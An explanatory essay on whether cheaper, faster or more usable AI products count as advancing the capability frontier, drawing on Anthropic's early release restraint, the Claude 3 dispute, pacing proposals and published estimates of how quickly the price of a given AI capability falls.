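# Whether cheaper, faster and easier-to-use AI products advance the frontier when they add no new capability

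## Why the question is asked, and the background it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) release new models and products every few weeks. Some can do something that no earlier system could do at any price, such as prove a theorem that every earlier model had failed to prove. Others do familiar work for less money. Suppose a law firm pays 3 cents each time a model summarises a contract, and the next model writes summaries of the same quality for 0.3 cents. The firm could already have bought the same summaries from the old model. But an archive with ten million old contracts can now summarise all of them for $30,000 instead of $300,000, and may decide that the job is worth doing.

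The theorem-proving model plainly advances the frontier of AI, in the everyday sense of the outer edge of what the technology can do. People in the field disagree about whether the cheap summariser does, and about a model that gives the same answers faster, a small model that matches an older large one, and a better app around an unchanged model. ChatGPT is another such case, because its makers said it was not fundamentally more capable than models already on sale, yet it set off an industry race. The classification matters in practice because some developers who started out of concern for safety said they did not want to speed up AI capabilities, and it is hard to tell whether they kept to that without knowing which improvements count.

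### How companies make and sell a language model

Most of these products are built on a large language model, a program that predicts text. It reads and writes tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss is better. They often convert the loss into "perplexity". A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are,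 on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and is not much use as an assistant. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared several models from its rival OpenAI to show how much the second stage can add. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability.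 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. So even leaving aside price and speed, which model counts as more advanced can depend on the measure.

Inference means running a trained model. To write a reply, the model computes one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next, so a longer reply takes more chip time. Providers therefore charge by the token, usually with separate prices per million tokens for input and output. The law firm's 7,500-word contract is about 10,000 tokens, and a 750-word summary is about 1,000. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, reading the contract costs 2 cents and writing the summary costs 1 cent, for a total of 3 cents. To bring the total down to 0.3 cents, the provider has to cut those prices to 20 cents and $1 per million.

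Programmers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's computers and receive a reply. Most other people use an app, such as a chat window, free or by subscription, and never see a token price. Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer then has little control over what others charge for it or build around it.

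An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of budget. An agent can use far more tokens than a chat reply, so a change in price or speed matters more for agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Well-known examples are MMLU (undergraduate-level knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level reasoning) and GSM8K (basic mathematics). A headline benchmark score normally leaves out what the answers cost and how long they took.

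### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic's founders wanted a company that could do safety research on the most advanced models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed to stay close to the frontier because some dangers might appear only in near-human-level systems and some safety methods work only on large models. It also acknowledged that building such models may hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic called this a balancing act and described two ways it had held back.

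Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, and explicitly included research that makes language models more efficient. Efficiency gains account for a large part of price reductions, so Anthropic was treating the work behind a cheaper model as capabilities work.

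The other concerned release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

These two kinds of restraint cover different things. Holding Claude back until others had nearly caught up makes sense if the harm comes from showing the world a new ability, and on that view a cheaper version of a known ability does no harm. The publication rule also covered work on efficiency. Neither was a promise about future releases, since the publication rule described a general habit and holding Claude back was a past decision.

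Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made similar points in interviews. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had been relatively responsible, in that it had not caused the big acceleration of the previous winter. In another interview he said Anthropic should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art, without building models far bigger than other organisations were building or stirring up excitement about giant models.

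### The argument over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family of models. It said that the most capable, Opus, beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks, including the three above, and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Readers on forums where AI safety researchers gather objected that the company had promised not to do this. A post on one of these forums, LessWrong, titled *anthropic ai made the right call*, defended the release and drew a long exchange between critics and defenders.

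The case that a promise existed relies on private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Another person, who discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022, remembered that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for someone else to advance the frontier before catching up. Some critics thought the launch announcement itself broke the promise, whether or not Opus deserved the praise, because outsiders can hold a company to little besides its public statements.

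An Anthropic employee replied that they had been in these circles since before the company existed and had basically never heard of such a promise until Claude 3 came out. The employee wrote that senior staff had talked about thinking carefully about when to release, but that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy", and that the rest was an honest miscommunication, exaggerated as people repeated it. A critic countered that a different employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. The first employee answered that only the general talk about strategy had been widespread. When asked directly, Anthropic reportedly denied having any policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and said it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond it.

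Others were willing to assume there had been a promise but doubted that Opus broke it. They pointed out that, except on GPQA, Opus did not do much better on benchmarks than OpenAI's year-old GPT-4, and that it did worse than a later version of GPT-4. On this reading, any advance Opus made was too small to break a promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier.

No written promise has come to light, but at least two people who had spoken with Amodei recalled similar terms, so it is hard to believe the whole thing was a rumour. The most likely explanation is probably that Amodei described an intention in 2022 and some of his listeners took it as binding, though the evidence does not rule out something firmer.

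The LessWrong post defended the release on different grounds. It argued that if OpenAI alone had the best model, the company could charge high prices and attract most of the investment. With several comparable models on the market, investors would split their money and everyone would expect lower profits, so an equally good rival might even slow the leader down. This argument is about money and competition, and would apply equally to a rival that offered nothing new except a lower price. Claude 3 did include two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, which Anthropic sold as cheaper and faster than Opus, but they hardly figured in the dispute.

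### The company's position in 2026

Anthropic no longer keeps to second place, whatever it intended in 2022. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described it as the company currently winning the AI race, and for that reason doubted that its chief executive should decide how fast the race goes. He was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must improve AI capabilities more slowly. Amodei did not call for a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it.

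In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addressed the old tension openly. Anthropic's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. The strategy works better for a company in the lead, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. (The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, once contained a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*; Anthropic (2026) overhauled the policy in February.)

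Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not persuaded. He argued that a company that races to the front to set an example draws others into both races, which is a poor trade if the example falls well short of what safety requires. He also noted Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent from second place.

Amodei did attach specific measures to the essay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

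### What such a promise leaves open

Whether the 14-day wait applies to a model can depend on how the phrase is defined. Amodei presented the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Suppose that Anthropic trains a model that equals its predecessor on every task and costs a tenth as much to run. If the frontier means the hardest tasks that any AI can do, the model has not advanced it and no wait applies. Yet a research team with a fixed budget could now set ten times as many agents to work on the next model, which is the activity the wait is meant to delay. A model that works ten times faster raises much the same problem. A new app for an old model seems less closely connected to self-improvement, though it may bring in revenue to pay for the next training run.

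The commitment that Moskovitz believed he had heard is ambiguous in the same way. It doesn't specify how large an advance "meaningfully" permits or what kind of advance "frontier" covers. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have released any number of cheaper and faster models without coming close to breaking the promise, but the work behind many of those models would have counted as capabilities research under the definition the company gave in 2023.

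OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers use pretraining loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits. By Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, a limit on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan expects that companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Similarly, a limit that covered only new abilities would probably lead companies to put more effort into lowering prices and increasing speed.

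Some people have begun to write the missing definitions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to log what they use their chips for and to disclose how much goes to capabilities research and how much to other work such as serving customers. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing without pacing and 20% with it, while serving customers takes 51% with pacing. Using chips to run a cheap product for hundreds of millions of users would be welcome under this scheme.

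The research that made the product cheap is harder to classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exclude some activities, including "narrow product development", partly because giving outsiders access to the models spreads power and information about what the models can do. When in doubt, they would rather count too much than too little, and they suggest dropping the exemption for products if it makes the rule too hard to apply. Efficiency work would test that exemption early, because an engineer who finds a way to run a model on half the chips makes a cheaper product possible and also frees the other half for research.

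## Four meanings of "advancing the frontier"

"Advancing the frontier" can mean improving on the best that any AI can do, or on the best that a buyer can get for a given amount of money and time.

### One function, two frontiers

For one kind of task, such as answering graduate-level science questions, and a way of scoring the answers, let *F*(*p*, *t*) be the highest score anyone can get by spending at most *p* dollars per task and waiting at most *t* minutes. *F* never falls as *p* or *t* grows, because a buyer with more money or time can still do whatever a buyer with less could. The absolute capability frontier is the score that *F* approaches as both *p* and *t* grow without limit. The price-performance frontier is the whole function, which gives the best score at every combination of budget and deadline.

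One can also start from a score and find the smallest budget that reaches it. Economists have analysed factories this way since Farrell's work in 1957, and *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. If one attempt at a problem costs *C* dollars and succeeds with probability *R*, a correct answer costs *C*/*R* on average. For example, a model that charges 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs 5 cents per correct answer. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice the buyer also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. A problem's frontier cost is the lowest average cost per correct answer among all available models. If no model can solve the problem, *R* is zero for all of them and the frontier cost is infinite.

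On this view, a new ability and a lower price both reduce the cost of solving a problem. The first model to solve a problem lowers that cost from infinity to a finite figure, and a cheaper model lowers it further. Erol and colleagues call the size of the reduction the model's "gain". They usually include a human expert among the options, so the starting cost is finite. If an expert charges $50 for a solution, the first model to supply one for $40 has a gain of $10, and a model that charges $60 has no gain.

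Each type of task has its own frontier, with different models on it. Erol and colleagues found that in two-digit addition, a correct answer from the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 1/400 as much as one from OpenAI's o1. On a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, with the expert available as a fallback, o1 reduced the average cost of a correct answer to $8.07, while Llama-3.1-8B reduced it only to $18.58.

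### Four tests

Under a peak test, a release advances the frontier only if it raises the limit of *F*. The research group Epoch AI defines the frontier roughly this way. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, without accounting for price, and a model joins the frontier if it has the top score when it comes out. GPT-5 Pro joined with 150.29 points when GPT-5 had 150.00, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the score. Claude Opus 5 did not join in July 2026 because it scored 161.59, just below Claude Fable 5's 162.48.

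But *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that the same Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. Part of that gain did not carry over to a separate puzzle test, so it may overstate what the model had learned. Still, if the peak means the hardest tasks that any AI can do, there is a good case that Opus 5 raised it, and the combined index does not show this.

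A dominance test is easier to pass. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A release passes if no existing system dominates it and it doesn't duplicate one. When the only measures are score, price and time, a release passes if and only if it raises *F* at some point, even an obscure one. Kaliaperumal applied the test to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which has three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) that users can set to different levels of effort. Six of the 15 settings failed, including every setting of the mid-priced Terra. For each setting that failed, another offered a higher score at no extra cost, or an equal score for less.

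The result depends heavily on the list of measures, and almost any product passes if the list is long enough. Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier. Of the 23 benchmarks with results for both, Luna scored higher on nine and lower on 14. In recalling details from very long texts, it scored 41.3% to the flagship's 81.5%. If each benchmark counts separately, neither model dominates the other, even ignoring price.

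One can instead fix a budget and a deadline and ask whether *F* has risen at that point. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for budgets, using benchmark results and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates how fast scores rose among models that no earlier model dominated, then repeats the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. On the hard GPQA questions, the rate of progress fell by about half, so much of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending per question. The difference was much smaller on a mathematics benchmark and a software benchmark.

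This budget test needs costs as well as scores. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, began requiring every reported result to include efficiency after OpenAI's o3 model was run in two configurations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the larger configuration used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller.

The last test is use. A release advances the frontier in this sense if people get more done with AI than they did before, which means that their effective capability has gone up. Effective capability depends only partly on *F*. A user might have the money and time for a score of 80 and still get nothing, because they don't know that the model exists or can't work out how to ask it. The use test is the closest to what most people care about, but it is also the hardest to apply, since nobody can observe on the day of release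 whether people get more done.

### Four invented releases

Suppose only two models are on sale. The strong one scores 80, costs $1 per task and takes an hour. The weak one scores 60, costs 5 cents and takes four minutes. Suppose also, for now, that running a model several times on the same task doesn't help. The table applies the four tests to four possible releases. Each changes one thing about the strong model, except the third, which adds two points and costs a hundred times as much.

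| Release | New peak? | Undominated? | Better at a fixed budget and deadline? | More done by real users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score at a tenth of the price (80 points, 10 cents, one hour) | No | Yes | With 10 cents and an hour, yes (from 60 to 80). With $1 and an hour, no. | Probably, if the price had put people off |
| Same score twelve times faster (80 points, $1, five minutes) | No | Yes | With $1 and ten minutes, yes (from 60 to 80). With $1 and an hour, no. | Probably, if people could not wait an hour |
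| Two points higher at a hundred times the price (82 points, $100, one hour) | Yes | Yes | With $100 and an hour, yes (from 80 to 82). With $1 and an hour, no. | Only among the few who would pay $100 for two points |
| Same model with a better interface (80 points, $1, one hour) | No | No, unless ease of use is one of the measures | No | Probably, if the old interface had been the obstacle |

Of the four releases, only the expensive model passes the peak test, and it is likely to matter to the fewest people. The better interface can pass only the use test, unless someone adds ease of use to the list of measures. The cheap and fast releases pass the same tests but help different users. A student with 10 cents benefits from the cheap one, and an emergency dispatcher benefits from the fast one.

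A user with exactly $1 and an hour gets no higher score from any of the four. That result is a little misleading for the cheap release, which leaves the user 90 cents to spend on nine other tasks or on more attempts at the same one. Suppose the strong model succeeds on 80% of attempts, the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer. Running two attempts side by side then raises the chance of success to 96%. The second attempt would have cost another dollar before the price cut, but now costs 10 cents.

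The peak still does not move, because a buyer with unlimited money could always have paid for the second attempt. By definition, a change in price alone can't raise the limit of *F*, and neither can a change in speed if the task allows unlimited time. But some tasks, such as interpreting a live conversation, have a built-in deadline, and a model that takes an hour per sentence can't do that job at any price. For those tasks the limit over time makes little sense, and faster models may do something new.

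### A price cut paid for by investors

So far, *p* has been the price the buyer pays. Suppose a company cuts its price from $1 to 10 cents with no technical change and uses investors' money to cover the other 90 cents. Every user with 10 cents can now get a score of 80. The release passes the dominance and budget tests, and would probably pass the use test too. But the model needs as many chips and as much electricity as before, so *p* would not have changed if it meant the cost of production instead.

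In practice, the frontier that customers face can move backwards. Microsoft was losing more than $20 a month on the average subscriber to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, and up to $80 on some heavy users, according to the Chinese financial journalist 许 in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？*. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft moved all Copilot plans to billing by the token. Users on Reddit estimated that a single session with a coding agent could cost $30 to $40, more than the whole monthly allowance on a $19 plan. In the model of Erol and colleagues, the frontier cost never rises, because every model stays available once it is released. That assumption fails when a company ends a subsidy or withdraws a product.

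Outsiders can't easily tell how large a subsidy is. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran tasks on OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions and valued the tokens at the companies' API prices. The tokens were worth up to 70 times the subscription fee, according to 极客公园's *AI巨头的“Token补贴大战”，快打完了吗？* (2026). But an API price usually includes a profit, so the companies' real losses on these plans must be smaller than the ratio suggests. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so cheap plans don't necessarily mean that investors are funding the business as a whole.

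Other price cuts come from engineering. In June 2025 OpenAI reduced the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 for output. Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks model prices, quoted an OpenAI employee who credited the company's inference engineers. Willison also quoted a research manager there who said that the model's parameters were the same and had not been quantized (stored with fewer digits). This is very close to the cheap release in the table. If the explanation is complete, the cost of production fell as well as the price. However, outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how much of the cut came from engineering and how much from a thinner profit margin.

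A price can also change because its inputs change. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions during 2026, so neither reliably indicates the other. A published cost may also be a guess when there is no list price to base it on. ARC Prize twice revised its cost figures for the same o3 runs, first using o1-pro's price and later o3-pro's, although the amount of computation stayed the same.

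### Product and process innovation

The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, which national statistical agencies use to measure business innovation, distinguishes product innovations from process innovations. A firm makes a product innovation when it puts something on the market, whether new or improved, that is significantly different from its earlier goods and services. A process innovation is a new or improved way of working that the firm has brought into use. An engineer who finds a way to run a model on half the chips has made a process innovation. If the company passes the saving on to customers, it may also have made a product innovation, because the OECD lists affordability among the features that can make a product new. If the company keeps the old price, its production costs have fallen but customers have gained nothing, which is the reverse of the subsidy case.

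The OECD also lists convenience and usability, so a better interface can be a product innovation. Earlier definitions tied innovation to technological change, but the OECD dropped that link, partly to include services that greatly improved the user's experience without new technology. The OECD excludes price cuts that result from changes in outside prices, such as when a phone maker charges less for the same phone because a chip has become cheaper. By the same reasoning, a price cut funded by investors would not normally count either. A new pricing method, such as a flat monthly fee instead of per-token charges, might count, but as a process innovation in marketing.

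The OECD compares a product with the same firm's earlier products, so a company that copies a rival's cheap model counts as innovating even though buyers could already get the same thing elsewhere. The copy doesn't advance the price-performance frontier, because that requires improving on what everyone else offers.

### A million dollars a question, and a model in a vault

A model that answers questions no other AI can, at a million dollars each, would clearly pass the peak test. But *F* would stay the same for anyone with an ordinary budget, and hardly anyone would use the model. A drug company might still pay a million dollars to learn why a promising treatment fails. It probably wouldn't pay that for a question a human expert could settle for $500, and on that question the model's gain, in the sense of Erol and colleagues, would be zero.

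Real models have moved some way in this direction. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on the expensive o3 configuration. They also found that the cost of running the record-holding model on three benchmarks rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, even as the price of any given score fell quickly. Both can happen at once. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much computation, the record becomes ten times as expensive.

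It is also unclear who counts as "anyone" in the definition of *F*. Suppose a developer trains the strongest model in the world, tests it once and locks it in a vault. The absolute capability frontier covers any existing system, so by that definition it has advanced. But the public cannot use the model at any price, and a release index such as Epoch AI's would not include it. The OECD would not count it as a product innovation, because a product has to be available to its intended users, even if none of them buys it.

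A developer may instead keep a model from customers but use it for its own research, as Anthropic did with the first Claude in 2022. In the OECD's terms, this could be a process innovation. There are then two versions of *F*, one for the developer's staff and one for everyone else. Moskovitz remembered Anthropic promising not to advance the frontier "with a launch". Such a promise would restrict only the public version. Someone worried that AI will speed up its own development has more reason to watch the private version.

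### Whether only the peak matters

Someone concerned mainly with new dangers could argue for ignoring everything except the peak. On this view, the reason to watch the frontier is to catch dangerous abilities that no AI had before, such as designing a biological weapon or evading human control. The argument also assumes that these abilities appear first in the models of the companies that spend the most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to expect this. In its model, performance depends on how much a developer invests in training and how efficiently the money turns into performance. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level (the access effect) and lets each developer reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). If everyone shares the improvement, the biggest spenders stay ahead and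 encounter each new ability first.

The remaining premise is that new capabilities become cheap anyway. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price of using a language model of a given quality has also fallen quickly. If all these premises are right, a cheap release only brings forward a price drop that was already coming, and anyone trying to prevent harm can concentrate on the few leading companies.

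Prices fall because companies work to lower them, so even if a given price would be reached anyway, each release affects when. Suppose that a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software for $10,000 each. Few criminals will pay that, so hospitals have until the price reaches $10 to repair their systems. A company that reaches that price in six months instead of two years leaves hospitals eighteen fewer months for repairs, even though it hasn't raised peak capability. Pilz and colleagues make the general point that protective measures depend on the time between the discovery of a harmful ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people.

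They also allow for exceptions to the premise that dangers appear in the most advanced models. Some could come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3. A developer may also have the first model with a dangerous ability and not notice. Pilz and colleagues expect that some abilities will be discovered only once many people have access, so a cheap and popular release might reveal them.

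The case for using the whole function is that AI affects the world through the tasks people actually do with it, whether they are summarising contracts or attacking hospitals. Almost all of these people have a budget and a deadline, so the limit of *F* describes hardly anyone's situation. Lower prices and shorter waits raise *F* at the budgets and deadlines people have, sometimes from a useless level to a useful one. On this view, releases that bring them advance the frontier in the sense that matters most. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that a model which gets better scores by using dramatically more computation is a smaller practical advance than its scores suggest.

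The problem with this view is that it counts almost everything as an advance. *F* has a value for every combination of budget, deadline and type of task, and a company can usually find one for which its product is the best available. Nine of the fifteen GPT-5.6 settings were undominated within their own family. A developer that promised never to raise *F* for any combination could therefore sell very little.

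One could measure how much a release raises the frontier and ignore small amounts. Erol and colleagues measure this gain in dollars, averaged over a set of problems. Someone still has to choose the problems, and a gain per problem can badly understate the effect of cheap products. A fall in price from $10 to $1 counts as $9, while a fall from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent counts as less than a penny, even if people then use the model a billion times a day. One could multiply each gain by the number of times people will use the model at the new price, but a developer deciding whether a release would break its promise can only estimate that number in advance.

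## How fast the price of a given capability falls

In the hospital example, the price of finding a software flaw fell a thousandfold, and how much repair time the hospitals lose to an early release depends on how fast the price was falling anyway. A thousandfold drop takes three years if the price falls tenfold a year, and more than thirteen if it falls 40% a year. Researchers have published estimates close to both rates, and some far faster. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers measured different things.

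### The cost of running a benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it would cost to run each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. Epoch AI publishes these token counts, which include tokens used for reasoning before the answer, along with the models' scores. The prices came from Internet Archive copies of lists that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, had posted between April 2024 and November 2025. Where several providers sold the same model, the researchers used the lowest price.

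They did this for GPQA-Diamond (the hard subset of the GPQA science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix problems in real software. They had 138 prices for 93 models on the science benchmark, but only 21 prices for 19 models on the software benchmark. They left out models listed at zero, which were probably promotions, and price rises that occurred when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model. The second exclusion makes sense for measuring technical progress, but it biases the result towards falling prices, because anyone who relied on that provider had to pay more.

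They then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price) = *a* + *b* · logit(score) + *c* · *t*

Here *t* is the date in years, and the logit of a score *s* between 0 and 1 is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient *b* measures how much more a better score costs at any one time, and *c* measures how the price of a given score changes each year. If *c* is −1.67, for instance, the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

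Their main results cover only models that no earlier model dominated, on the grounds that a sensible buyer would ignore the rest.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, undominated models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

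The headline figure of a 5- to 10-fold fall per year comes from the first two rows. The software engineering estimate is similar, but it rests on 13 observations, and its interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50% per year. These data therefore can't rule out that the price of a given level of software engineering capability did not change.

A single yearly rate also hides large differences between levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by science score and tracked the cheapest in each group. The price fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom group. Prices fell faster for new, expensive abilities than for those that were already cheap, which had less far to fall.

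### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because models need less computation, because computation costs less, or because sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate these three causes. Many providers can sell the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the prices of all models fall faster than those of open-weight models, the difference probably reflects shrinking profits at companies with closed models.

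On the science questions, prices fell 5.3-fold a year for all undominated models and 4.6-fold for the open-weight ones. The ratio between these rates, about 1.15, is the factor for competition. The cost of a given amount of hardware performance was falling by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves about 3.2, which the paper attributes to algorithms. On the mathematics questions, the algorithmic factor is almost the same, at 3.3, but the factor for competition is about 2.5. Prices therefore seem to have fallen faster on the mathematics questions mainly because sellers' margins shrank.

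The algorithmic factor is whatever remains after the other two, so it includes better training data, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on the science questions. It also describes only the open-weight models with the highest scores for their price. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone would explain.

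Still, if the threefold figure is roughly right, most of the price decline comes from the kind of efficiency work that Anthropic counted as capabilities research in 2023. With cheaper hardware alone, a thousandfold drop would take about 19 years.

### Dearer records and slower progress at a fixed price

The estimated threefold to eighteenfold yearly rise in the cost of running the record-holding model is based on very few models. Only seven set records on the science benchmark and five on each of the others. But a rise is plausible, because newer models are often larger and reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best models may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. They also expect more expensive inference to slow research, because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of tasks.

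They found that progress on the science questions is about half as fast at a fixed price by reversing the equation so that it predicts the logit of the score. Among undominated models, the logit rose by 1.30 a year without a control for the cost of the run and by 0.68 with one. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second.

The comparison depends on which models are included. Record-holders alone improved by 1.00 a year, so progress at a fixed price was about a third slower than progress in the records, rather than half. Controlling for price among the record-holders made no difference, though seven models are too few to say much. The control mattered less in mathematics and software than in the main comparison, lowering the rate from 2.6 to 2.2 in mathematics and from 1.10 to 0.89 in software. One possible explanation given in the paper is that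 reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making each answer more expensive.

On science questions, then, users had to pay more for a good part of the advance in top performance. Someone on a fixed budget gets that part only when a cheaper release brings the price down.

### Estimates from 1.7-fold to 900-fold a year

Erol and colleagues tracked the average cost of a correct answer, which they call cost-of-pass, from May 2024 to February 2025. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it halved every 2.6 months, a 24.5-fold fall per year. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it halved every 7.1 months, or 3.2-fold per year. In both cases the cost fell towards a floor, and only the part above the floor halved at that rate. On basic arithmetic and factual knowledge, the cost dropped sharply with the first few releases and then levelled off.

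They also calculated how much each family of models lowered costs, by removing that family and measuring how much the cost rose. Models priced below $1 per million tokens accounted for a 93.5% reduction in the cost of two-digit addition, but only 0.2% on AIME. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, accounted for 81% on AIME despite their higher token prices. So an expensive model that gets the answer right more often may lower the cost of a hard task the most.

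Users can also try to lower the cost themselves. Erol and colleagues found that running a model three or four times and taking the most common answer did not reduce the cost of a correct answer on any benchmark. They cut the cost by half on the hard science questions and by 17% on AIME by having the model first estimate how many tokens it needed and then keep to that budget.

Epoch AI has published several estimates. The widest range is in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), which reports that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. A more cautious Epoch AI commentary, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, estimates that the price of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would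 cost $500 two years later. The commentary adds that the fall may slow, since a model can probably shrink only so far before it is too small for the job.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of a given AI capability was falling 13-fold a year, or 47% per quarter. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes the estimate, which covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. For each score, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach it at each date. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the overall price decline at four times the pace of that for DNA sequencing and six times that for computing power.

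In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. That is about 80-fold a year, far above their average but consistent with their finding that the price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before rivals catch up.

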